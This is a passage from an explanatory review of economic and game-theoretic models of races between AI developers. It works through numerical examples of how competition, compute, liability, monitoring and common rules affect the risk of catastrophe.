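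If the leader only paid the laggard to stay out, the gap between them would grow until the laggard was too far behind to race, and the leader could then stop paying. A laggard that expects this has reason to start racing before that point. A leader that expects the laggard to do so has reason to stop paying even earlier, so the agreement can unravel from the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to punish the leader for breaking the agreement.

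Secret research can also ruin the agreement, because the laggard could try to overtake the leader while still receiving the leader's technology. Stafford and Trager find that the agreement can hold even if the leader can't observe the laggard's research at all, for instance when transformative AI is probably a long way off or when accidents are likely enough to deter secret research.

Their precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states with nuclear weapons share civilian nuclear technology with states that agree not to acquire them. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, although security guarantees from allies also help explain this. Some studies the paper cites find that civilian assistance makes states more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes states less likely to start a weapons programme.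 With AI, it may be harder to share useful knowledge without also helping the laggard towards the technology it has agreed not to pursue.

### A single winner, and safety that only costs speed

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the first AI can cause a disaster. This assumption makes sense if the winner can immediately stop everyone else from building an AI. Otherwise, as Roussel and colleagues note about their own model, a loser might carry on and cause a disaster later.

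Emery-Xu and colleagues examine this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. Suppose the two count equally in the first example, where nobody knows any team's capability. Each team's caution now protects it only half as much if it wins, but slows it just as much as before. Safety falls from 0.75 to 0.375, and the risk of disaster rises from 25% to 62.5%. The same change raises risk in their simulations of the other two cases. If several developers can each cause a disaster, the single-winner model therefore probably understates the danger.

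The model may instead overstate the risk by assuming that safety work only slows a team down. Some safety work also makes a system more reliable or useful, and teams would do that work even in an all-out race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model by Stafford and others in which spending on safety and spending on research make each other more worthwhile. Even when safety slows a team down, research can reduce the slowdown. Halving the slowdown from complete safety has the same effect in the model as doubling µ, so the last row of the table also shows the result of that change. The risk falls from 25% to zero if teams know nothing, from 50% to 15% if each knows its own capability, and from 52% to 30% if they know everything.

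The teams in the model also know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that real developers are likely to disagree about what is safe, even if all of them are trying to be responsible. Among equally capable teams, one that underestimates the danger would take fewer precautions and so be more likely to win. The winner's estimate of the risk would therefore tend to be too low.

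## Dividing resources between speed and safety, and putting numbers in

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gives up speed for safety by choosing a point on a scale. A developer with a fixed budget has to divide its resources between speed and safety, because it can't use the same chip or researcher for both. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that face this choice. Putting resources into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting them into safety lowers the risk that AGI causes a disaster but delays its arrival.

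In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed and makes disaster more likely. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though AGI is bad for them on average. Giving each firm more resources lowers the risk of disaster when there are fewer firms than this critical number and raises it when there are more.

### A race with a fixed budget

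A simplified race with invented numbers behaves the same way. Suppose *n* identical developers each have resources *R* and put a share *z* of *R* into speed. Each reaches AGI at a rate of *Rz* a year, and the first AGI causes a disaster with probability *z*. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, and a disaster is worth −1 to everyone. The developers discount future payoffs at a rate *r* of 10% a year.

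If Alder reaches AGI first, it expects (1 − *z*) − *z*, or 1 − 2*z*. Let *U* be the value to Alder of the race as it stands. Moving a little more into speed gives Alder an extra chance of winning now instead of continuing the race, which is worth 1 − 2*z* − *U*. It also makes Alder's AGI more dangerous, which costs 2*z* in the same units. The two balance when

*z* = (1 − *U*)/4.

A developer that expects a lot from the race is therefore careful, and one that expects little takes more risk. If all *n* developers choose the same share,

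*U* = *Rz*[1 − (*n* + 1)*z*]/(*nRz* + *r*).

Suppose the industry would produce AGI in a year on average if it put all its resources into speed. Solving the two equations gives the following results.

| Developers | Share for speed, and risk of disaster | Average wait for AGI | Each developer's average payoff when AGI arrives | Risk if each developer's resources double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
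| 1 | 14.5% | 6.9 years | 0.71 | 11.6% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 4.5 years | 0.17 | 21.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 4.0 years | 0 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 26.5% | 3.8 years | −0.08 | 26.8% |

A developer with no rivals hurries only because it discounts the future. With more developers, each is less likely to win the prize and more likely to suffer a disaster that another causes, so the race is worth less to it and it has less to lose by rushing.

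### Why developers race at a loss

With four developers, AGI arrives safely 73.5% of the time, but Alder wins only a quarter of those races. Its average payoff on arrival is 0.184 − 0.265, or −0.08, so all four would be better off if nobody raced.

But if Alder stops alone, the other three carry on, so Alder can still suffer a disaster but can no longer win the prize. After discounting, its expected payoff falls from −0.06 to −0.18. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda says firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

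*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a related argument about AGI, that a catastrophe shared by all players doesn't affect any player's decision to race. This holds only if a player's own participation doesn't change the danger. In the example, Alder's participation barely changes the chance that AGI is disastrous, but it makes AGI arrive sooner.

Bueno de Mesquita thinks this situation can also explain why some AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that binds everyone relieves a firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety, so the firm may support the rule out of self-interest.

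### When extra resources make the race safer

More resources bring AGI closer in every row of the table. With two developers, AGI is good for them on average, so having it sooner makes the race more valuable and each developer more careful. With four, AGI is bad for them on average, so having it sooner makes the race less valuable and each developer less careful. The changes are small in this example. Dziuda concludes that governments might do best to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

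The critical number depends on how the firms value a disaster. If a disaster is *D* times as bad for them as winning is good, the critical number in this example is 2 + 1/*D*. It is 3 when *D* is 1, and 2.1 when *D* is 10. If the firms bear so little of the damage that *D* is 0.25, it rises to 6, but the risk of disaster with six firms is then 40%. Firms in a market below the critical number expect to gain, but the market may therefore still be very dangerous for the public.

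### The price of compute

In 2023, Jensen and colleagues asked a similar question about resources that developers buy. Performance in their model is proportional to the compute spent on it, raised to a power *β*. Compute spent on safety, *X*ₛ, gives

odds of no disaster = *AX*ₛ^*α*/performance^*θ*

where *θ* measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If a developer buys *c* times as much compute for both purposes, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of *c*^(*α* − *θβ*). With *α* and *β* both 1/2, doubling compute multiplies the odds by 1.41 when *θ* is 0 and by 0.71 when it is 2.

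Jensen and colleagues find that for two identical developers, cheaper compute makes disaster less likely if *θ* is below *α*/*β* and more likely if *θ* is above it. Whether more resources help therefore depends on the technology in their model, while in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model it depends on the number of firms.

The report on the 2023 model also covers discounts for one developer. If safety gets much harder with performance, a discount does less harm when it goes to the more productive developer, because this eases the competitive pressure on the leader. When *θ* is very high, giving no discount is best. If safety is easy to combine with performance, helping the weaker developer can be better, because it would otherwise neglect safety to keep up.

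Even helping the more careful developer can backfire. Suppose one developer considers a disaster twice as bad as its rival does. If the careful developer gets cheap compute, the careless one reduces safety to compete. If the careless developer gets it instead, it can put more into safety, and the careful one reduces safety by less in response than the careless one would have. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of values rather than by proving them.

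### Does every extra developer add danger?

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors from the 2026 model, which Polborn later developed with two other researchers. In the 2025 model, each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its AI. A looser AI is stronger, but above some unknown level of looseness it causes a catastrophe for everyone. The danger depends only on the loosest AI, so a developer with stricter rules than a rival can relax them to the rival's level without adding to the danger. As a result, in every equilibrium where developers don't randomize their choices, all developers are equally loose, and the one that most wants to win determines how loose they can be.

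A catastrophe costs each player 1, winning is worth *π*, and the chance of winning follows Tullock's rule with a power of *α*. If the dangerous level is equally likely to be anywhere in a range, Polborn's formula for the risk in the safest equilibrium with *N* developers is

1/[1 + *N*²(1 + *π*/*N*)/((*N* − 1)*απ*)].

With *π* = 0.1 and *α* = 30, the formula gives a risk of 42% for two developers, 39% for three and 21% for ten. But it ensures only that no developer gains from a small deviation. If nine developers stayed at the level the formula gives for ten, the tenth would gain by making its AI 10% looser, because its chance of winning would rise from 10% to 66%. When larger deviations are also ruled out, the risk is about 40% with three developers and 34% with ten. In this example, the risk is still highest with two developers, but by less than the formula suggests.

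The two models give different results because their assumptions about danger differ. In Polborn's, a developer that loosens its rules can cause a catastrophe even if it would have lost the contest. That risk stays the same when rivals join, but loosening the rules slightly becomes less likely to decide who wins. In the simplified race above, only the winner's AGI is dangerous, so a developer with many rivals also has less reason to worry about its own recklessness.

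Competition can even make developers too slow. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two firms each choose whether to deploy an AI product immediately or test it first. A firm that deploys before its rival gets a larger share of the market, but the rival learns from what happens. If the first-mover advantage is strong, both may deploy too early. If testing reveals little and the products are likely to share the same flaws, each may wait for the other to deploy first. The model assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe product, so it does not fit irreversible disasters well.

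### A takeoff with numbers

None of these models gives the actual risk from AI, because their inputs are invented or left unspecified. Gan assigns numbers to a model of a contest between three labs during what he calls the takeoff, the period from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts.

Each lab's compute doubles every six months. The lab chooses a constant share for capabilities research, spends 5% on safety and uses the rest to serve customers. Research becomes ten times as productive over the takeoff. Safety knowledge accumulates month by month, and a year's worth cuts the danger at every later capability level by about 64%.

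The hazard is the rate at which a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. In Gan's model, one part of the hazard depends on how capable the AI is, and the other on how quickly its capability is rising. Safety knowledge reduces both. If the hazard adds up to *H* over the takeoff, the probability of disaster is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). A probability of 75% corresponds to an *H* of 1.39.

Slower development gives a lab more safety knowledge at each capability level but also more months of exposure. Gan calls the net reduction in *H* from one more month of delay the value of a month. When all three labs put half their compute into research, that value is about 8.3%, so another month would lower *H* by about 0.083.

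If there is no disaster, every lab keeps a business worth *B*, and the winner also gets a prize worth 3*B*. Under Gan's logit rule, arriving a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.5% because the lab is more likely to win, and by another 0.25% because it gets paid sooner.

If only one lab slows down, total hazard falls by a third of the value of a month, because the other two labs are as dangerous as before. The lab accepts the delay only if that third is at least 2.75%, so the value of a month must be at least 8.25%. Under a common rule, all three labs slow down together and nobody's odds change. The loss from a month of delay is then only 0.25%, so the delay is worthwhile if the value of a month is higher than that.

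### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Racing differs from the common rule because labs compete for the prize and because each lab ignores the danger it creates for its rivals. Gan removes these two causes separately and together.

| What drives the labs | Value of a month needed to accept delay | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
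| Both forces | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Ignored danger only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Removing the contest first lowers the probability of disaster from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it second lowers the probability from 33% to 5.8%, which closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters so much because the forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the benefit of slowing down needs three times as strong a reason to slow down, however much it gains from speed.

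The common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, which excludes the public's losses from a disaster and its benefits from better AI. The labs can tolerate such a long wait because they discount the future by only 3% a year. If the rule could delay AI by at most 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7% and the probability of disaster would still be 47%.

The research share of 0.06% also depends on compute continuing to double every six months. By month 69, a lab would have about 2,900 times as much compute as at the start, so 0.06% of it would be more than the lab's entire original supply. Investors might not pay for that growth if capabilities were advancing so slowly.

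### Where the numbers come from

Gan takes four of the inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal for domestic AI regulation: three companies, a takeoff of 18 months at full speed, and a chance of irreversible AI takeover of 75% without regulation and about 40% with it. The AI Futures Project gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast a takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI safe.

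The 40% figure is for a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. Gan treats it as the result of a 12-month pause in capability research and uses it to calculate how quickly safety knowledge accumulates. That rate determines how much the labs gain by waiting, so an important part of the model depends on a number meant for a different policy.

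The racing result is also an input, since Gan chose the contest's sensitivity to produce a research share of 50%. The model calculates what would happen without the contest, but it doesn't test whether the contest makes labs hurry. Discounting and ignored danger can account for only 0.75 of the 8.25 percentage points that the fit requires, and Gan attributes the rest to the prize. If labs hurry because they underestimate the danger or need to satisfy investors, the model would count that as part of the contest.

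The calibration fails for some plausible takeoff lengths. When the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no sensitivity makes a 50% research share an equilibrium. The same total danger is spread over fewer months, so each extra month of exposure is worse and slowing down achieves less. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals chose 50% would do better either by slowing almost to a stop or by racing as fast as possible. If Gan keeps the original sensitivity instead of refitting it, labs put 95% of their compute into research and the probability of disaster is 77%, so the failed calibration doesn't mean that short takeoffs are safer.

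The fit also fails if the probability of disaster at full speed is below about 11.8%, because labs would then exceed 50% even with no prize. Gan reports that the median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, but he expects the risk from a full-speed takeoff to be higher than these general estimates.

At 25%, the model works but the contest matters less. Removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap and removing it second closes 20%, for an average of 44%. The common rule still reduces the risk to 3.8%. The finding that a common rule helps is therefore more robust than the estimate of how much of the danger comes from the contest.

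### What the models imply for policy

The same calibration gives the effect of several policies.

| Policy in Gan's model | Labs' research share | Probability of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Two labs instead of three | 11% | 53% |
| One lab limits itself to 0.06% | 35% for the other two | 57% |
| Every lab spends 25% on safety | 75% | 54% |
| Common limit of 5% on research | 5% | 40% |
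| Common limit of 0.06% on research | 0.06% | 5.8% |

Gan finds that the race is safer with fewer developers, as do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs may race less hard as more of them join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates with up to five labs. Neither result accounts for what users lose when developers merge. In the doctor's example, losing one of two rival advisers ended the honest advice that competition had produced.

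The papers differ more on whether one developer should hold back. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that can convincingly commit to more safety should lead its competitors to slow down as well, which can leave everyone better off. This also happens in the simplified two-developer race. If Alder commits to a speed share of 20% instead of 22.1%, Birch cuts its own to 21.6%, and both gain. But if Alder committed to 10%, it would lose more than it gained from Birch's response.

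In Gan's model, rivals don't respond to a small amount of restraint by one lab. If the lab goes down to 0.06%, they respond somewhat, but they arrive about four years earlier. By Gan's formulas, the lab's chance of winning falls from 33% to about 1% and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though the world is safer. Its restraint achieves 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to every lab.

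Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can reduce the total risk in some circumstances. Suppose a government adds a perfectly safe project to the simplified race that would take ten years on average if it worked alone. With four private developers, the total risk falls from 26.5% to 19%, and the private developers become slightly more careful because the race now has a better chance of ending well. With two, the total risk falls from 22.1% to 16%, but the private developers speed up a little because the project might take a prize they expected to win.

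*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the 2023 model by one of its creators, suggests that compute discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than simply making compute cheaper or more expensive.

In Gan's model, publishing all capability findings immediately would slow labs as much as the common rule, because no lab could get ahead and so none would gain by racing. In practice, labs could delay publication or keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use what they published. The AI Futures Project applies the same idea more narrowly, proposing that companies spend at least 25% of their compute on safety research and publish the results. A company that secretly used this compute to improve capabilities would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors.

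Audits reduce risk less if labs remain free to choose their speed. Gan applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits, and concludes that it will not slow the race. If audits led every lab to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, labs would put the other 75% into research, and the probability of disaster would be 54%. If a common rule also limited research, the probability would be 4.1%.

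This is still a large reduction from 75%, about as large as removing one of the three labs. Gan's model may also exaggerate how much labs would speed up, because speeding up that much would leave them no compute to serve customers. The model leaves income from customers during the takeoff out of the labs' payoffs, but real labs need that income to pay for compute.

Gan's conclusion would not apply to an auditor who could stop a lab. If a lab had to show that its risk was below a legal limit before continuing, it could no longer get closer to the prize by letting research outpace its safety work. The AI Futures Project considers such a limit the best long-term option, but warns that companies would press the assessors to report low risks and that a government could use the assessments to punish companies it disliked. A limit on research compute is cruder but easier to audit.

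## Letting the race unfold over time

In most of the models so far, developers choose once. Even in Gan's calibrated race, each lab picks one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff. Real developers see each other's releases and can change speed in response, so what Alder does today depends partly on what it expects Birch to do next. This can make restraint easier, because a developer that breaks an understanding has to consider how its rival will respond. But slowing down also gives a rival time to catch up, which can make restraint harder.

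### Two kinds of strategy

If Alder can change speed at any moment, its strategy has to specify a speed for every possible situation. A Markov strategy bases that choice only on the current state, such as how capable each developer's AI is and how far safety work has come. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a set of Markov strategies, one for each developer, in which no developer can gain by changing its own strategy, whatever the starting state. In such an equilibrium, Birch responds to Alder's lead in the same way whether Alder gained it by breaking an agreement or always had it.

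A strategy may also depend on everything that has happened so far. For example, Birch could keep to a safe pace until Alder exceeds it, and then race forever. Strategies like this can be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but only if the players' strategies form an equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that nobody expects. This rules out empty threats. If Birch would do better by slowing down again after Alder exceeded the safe pace, Alder could ignore Birch's threat to race forever.

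### A race against a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose their speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1.

A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can occur at any time while the more capable firm is above the threshold, but not while it is at or below it. The hazard rises or stays the same as that firm moves further above the threshold, and the other firm's capability does not affect it. Pausing does not remove the danger at once, because an AI already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety work catches up.

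A firm with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns profit at a rate of

*e*^(*αA* − *βB*).

A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more if both advance. They discount future profits at a rate *r*, which must be above *α* − *β*.

The outcome depends on three comparisons. Each value below is a multiple of the firm's current rate of profit, starting with the leader on the threshold.

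- If both firms pace, meaning that they advance together at speed *g*, profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) without danger. This is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).
- If both race forever, profits grow at *α* − *β* until a disaster ends them. This is worth 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *h*), where *h* is the effective hazard. Fudenberg and Koh define *h* as the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the actual hazard, which may rise during the race.
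- If the leader paces alone and its racing rival is too far behind to catch up, the leader's profit grows at only *gα* − *β*. This is worth 1/(*r* − *gα* + *β*).

Pacing together is better than racing together when *h* is above (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down. Pacing alone is better than racing when *h* is above (1 − *g*)*α*. The second cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone loses the growth from its own progress, while its rival's progress continues to hurt it.

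Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two cutoffs separate three regimes. Below the lower cutoff, racing is a Markov perfect equilibrium, but permanent pacing from a tie on the threshold is not. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above the higher cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing by both firms at all times is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The table also includes *r* = 3, the value in Fudenberg and Koh's illustration.

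| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces alone | Equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.1 | 0.323 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Pacing only |

The model's unit of time can have any length. If it is 30 years, the firms discount profits at 10% a year, and an effective hazard of 0.9 per unit is 3% a year.

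### Why a leader will not slow down alone

At an effective hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing. Suppose Alder is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1 over Birch, and Birch is racing. If Alder paces, Birch catches up after 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 units of time. Until then, Alder's profit is constant, because its own progress raises that profit as fast as Birch's progress lowers it. Alder's profit over that period is worth (1 − *e*^(−0.6))/3, or 0.150, and discounting multiplies the value of everything afterward by *e*^(−0.6), or 0.549.

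If Birch keeps racing after catching up, Alder has to race as well, and its total is 0.150 + 0.549 × 0.3448 = 0.3396. Alder would have got 0.3448 by racing from the start, so it doesn't slow down. But if Birch starts pacing once they are level, the same slowdown gives Alder 0.150 + 0.549 × 0.4 = 0.3699. In this example, Alder loses little by slowing down if Birch keeps racing, so it should slow down if it thinks the chance that Birch will reciprocate is above about 17%.

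In the pacing equilibrium, Birch still races while it is behind. This adds no danger, because the hazard depends only on the leader, and the sooner Birch catches up, the more reason Alder has to wait. An observer who sees a laggard developing at full speed therefore can't conclude that pacing has failed. They would need to see whether the laggard slows down when it draws level.

Pacing also has to begin early enough. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold. If the firms are tied and more than about 0.06 above the threshold, they prefer to race even in the pacing equilibrium, because they would lose too much profit and face too much danger while waiting for safety work to catch up. With a time unit of 30 years, that distance above the threshold corresponds to about 3.7 years of safety work.

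Faster safety work favours pacing. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at a constant hazard of 0.9. But when the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety work moves almost as fast as the firms can, because the frontier then pulls away from the threshold so slowly that racing adds little danger for a long time.

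### The threat of racing later

When strategies can depend on past play, the firms can sustain pacing by threatening that both will race forever if either departs from the agreed pace. The threat is credible when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, because racing is then a best reply to racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in this case, permanent pacing is a subgame-perfect outcome exactly when each firm values it at least as much as mutual racing at every capability level they would reach.

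For the profits in the example, this condition again gives the lower cutoff, 0.5, so the threat can sustain pacing only at hazards where Markov strategies already could. Its advantage is that it also works for many other profit functions, including ones that differ between the firms.

A richer choice of strategies does not always make the race safer, either. If the firms are patient enough, they can earn more than they would by pacing by taking long turns at risky development, with each holding back while the other moves ahead. They are cooperating, but they accept a risk of disaster to do it. One set of values that meets the conditions for this equilibrium is *r* = 1.2 and a constant hazard of 0.7, with *α*, *β* and *g* as before.

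At the other extreme, if *h* is below the lower cutoff and *r* + *h* is above (*α*² + *β*²)/(*α* − *β*), the only subgame-perfect outcome from a tie on the threshold is endless racing. The bound on *r* + *h* is 5 in the example, so the result does not apply at *r* = 3. With that *r* and a hazard of 0.4, permanent pacing is still impossible, but Fudenberg and Koh's theorem does not determine whether the firms could sustain something other than constant racing.

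### When progress is hidden

The threat of future racing is weaker if a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that a new AI becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when its developer deploys it, after a fixed lag *L*. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can race for a time *L* before its rival responds, building a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) that it keeps for as long as both race.

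Their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing remains a Nash equilibrium. The values below are for the same example, with a constant hazard above the threshold.

| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing | If a unit of time is 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.04 | 15 months |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 6 years |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 18 years |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag | Any lag |

In this example, a lag of a few months matters only if pacing is barely better than racing. Other values could make shorter lags matter more, and Fudenberg and Koh did not choose theirs to match the AI industry. They suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track it. Their model assumes that an AI is harmless before deployment, so it omits another reason for such monitoring, which is that a developer's internal systems might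 cause a disaster.

In *Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh published two months earlier, a firm that stops developing can never start again, and all danger ends once both firms have stopped. With the same profit function and a rising hazard, firms that observe each other perfectly stop when the hazard reaches *α*. Both would be better off stopping at *α* − *β*, but a firm that stopped then would see its rival continue and could not punish it by resuming development. Being able to restart therefore helps firms cooperate, although it also makes a promise to stop less final.

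The earlier paper also models the case where firms learn only after a random delay that a rival has stopped. In its numerical example, firms discount profits at 10% a year and face a hazard of 1 a year, with *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.25. Racing forever is then an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than 15 years.

Shorter delays can matter if a firm fears that its rival will never stop, whatever the cost. For example, each firm might think there is only an 8% chance that the other is rational.

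| Average delay | Outcome for two rational firms |
| --- | --- |
| 3 years | Stopping together at once and racing forever are both equilibria |
| 18 months | Both race forever |
| 3 months | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

Faster detection does harm at first because each side loses less by waiting to stop. If Alder will soon learn whether Birch has stopped, Alder would rather keep racing until it knows, and Birch reasons the same way. When detection is faster still, Alder can stop first without losing much, because a rational Birch would soon notice and follow. Better monitoring can therefore undermine an agreement that depends on both sides stopping together, and it may need to improve much more before it helps.

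### When a shared disaster does not deter anyone

David Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, and the first deployment ends the race. Suppose deployment costs 10 and the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. A safe AGI is worth *V* to the player who deploys it and nothing to the other, while both players lose 100 in a disaster.

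Alder's expected payoff is 0.8*V* − 20 − 10 if it deploys first and −20 if Birch does. The expected loss of 20 from disaster is the same either way, so Alder prefers to be first whenever *V* is above 12.5. Yet deploying has a positive expected payoff only when *V* is above 37.5. At *V* = 25, for example, Alder expects to lose 10 by deploying and 20 by letting Birch deploy.

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If each player loses 1,000 instead of 100 in a disaster, the lower threshold stays at 12.5 and the upper one rises to 262.5, so a worse disaster makes the region larger. The lower threshold does depend on the probability of disaster. It rises to 20 if the chance of a safe AGI falls to 50%, because the first player is then less likely to get the prize.

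A player that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If Alder thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and Birch's has a 75% chance, Alder's threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. Doubling the loss from a disaster to 200 lowers the threshold to zero, so the players who worry most about disaster may race hardest.

These results assume that if Alder waited, Birch would deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. Tan defends this assumption by saying his model covers a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. Suppose instead that if Alder waits, Birch deploys with probability *q*, and otherwise nobody deploys. At *V* = 25, Alder's expected loss from waiting is 20*q*, so it deploys only if *q* is above 50%. If the loss from the disaster is 1,000, Alder deploys only if *q* is above 95%. The size of the disaster therefore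 deters Alder again once waiting has some chance of preventing it.

Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence illustrates the same point. He assumes that a state survives if it doesn't strike first, and under that assumption the damage from war raises the threshold for attacking.

One argument for Tan's assumption is that if both players expect AGI to become valuable enough to deploy at a profit, each may want to deploy just before the other, which can move deployment earlier and earlier until they deploy at a loss. But Tan derives his thresholds by comparing payoffs at a single moment, and leaves the best time to deploy to future research. Although his model lets safety improve with time, the comparison doesn't count the benefit to Alder of extra safety research that might happen before Birch deploys.

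Tan proposes two remedies that would make the two payoffs differ again. The first is a liability that falls only on the player who deploys, who must post the money in advance. In the example, the liability would have to be 200, the combined loss of both players, to prevent deployment that leaves them worse off in total. Tan concedes that nobody could post enough to cover an existential disaster. The second remedy is to share the prize, and in the example the loser would need 40% of it.

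### Deploying too early or waiting too long

In the two-period model by Choi and colleagues, a firm can benefit from waiting because it can test its product or learn from its rival before deploying. A firm alone in the market earns 1 per period from a safe product, but pays a liability of 1 for an unsafe one before withdrawing it. Firms in the market together split these amounts.

Suppose each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, the correlation between the two risks is 0.5, and testing would find any flaw. A firm that deploys a safe product first keeps 70% of the market if its rival enters later. With equal weight on the two periods, the formulas give these payoffs.

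| Payoffs to Alder and Birch | Birch deploys now | Birch tests first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alder deploys now | 0.237, 0.237 | 0.252, 0.222 |
| Alder tests first | 0.222, 0.252 | 0.287, 0.287 |

If the first mover keeps less than about 65% of the market, testing is better whatever the rival does. Between about 65% and 81%, the firms face a trust problem, in which either both test or both deploy untested products. Above about 81%, deploying immediately is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The 81% threshold falls to 72% when the products are certain to share any flaw, because a firm with a safe product is then sure to face a safe rival later and so gains more from arriving first.

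With weaker tests, the firms may wait longer than is best for them jointly. Suppose any flaw is certain to affect both products, the chance of a flaw is 60%, tests miss it a quarter of the time, and the first mover keeps 60% of the market. If Alder deploys first, Birch learns whether its own product is safe without having to deploy it. Alder then expects a profit of 0.04 and Birch 0.16, a total of 0.20. If neither deploys in the first period, each expects about 0.07. Neither firm is willing to go first, although their joint profit would be higher if one did.

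A delay that is too long to maximize a firm's profit may still be good for society. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to the public is large enough and the two periods matter about equally, it is best if neither firm deploys in the first. Their remedies for early deployment include setting liability according to the public harm and reducing the first mover's advantage, for example by supporting open-weight models. They also see a case for direct regulation.

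### Why the models disagree

The models differ mainly in what waiting achieves and how a rival can respond to it.

| Model | What waiting achieves | How the rival can respond | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fudenberg and Koh, adjustable speeds | Less danger, if the rival slows down too | Change speed at any time | Racing, pacing or either, depending on the hazard |
| Fudenberg and Koh, irreversible stopping | An end to the danger, if the rival stops too | Stop for good | Firms stop late, or never if detection is slow |
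| Tan | Nothing, because the rival deploys anyway | No response after the first deployment | The cost of disaster deters nobody |
| Choi and colleagues | Information from tests or from the rival's experience | Enter later or stay out | Deployment too early or too late |

The model with adjustable speeds gives a result close to Tan's. If Alder is level with Birch, and Birch will race whatever happens, Alder can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because Birch then sets the frontier. Alder therefore races however great the hazard. It has a reason to slow down only if it is ahead, so that its own speed affects the danger, or if Birch might respond.

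This also explains why the models disagree about what would follow a small AI disaster that alarmed everyone. Tan predicts that such a disaster would slow the race only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example through liability. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that raised their estimate of the effective hazard from 0.4 to 0.9 could start pacing without any change in payoffs, but they might still keep racing, because both are equilibria at 0.9.

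### What these models leave out

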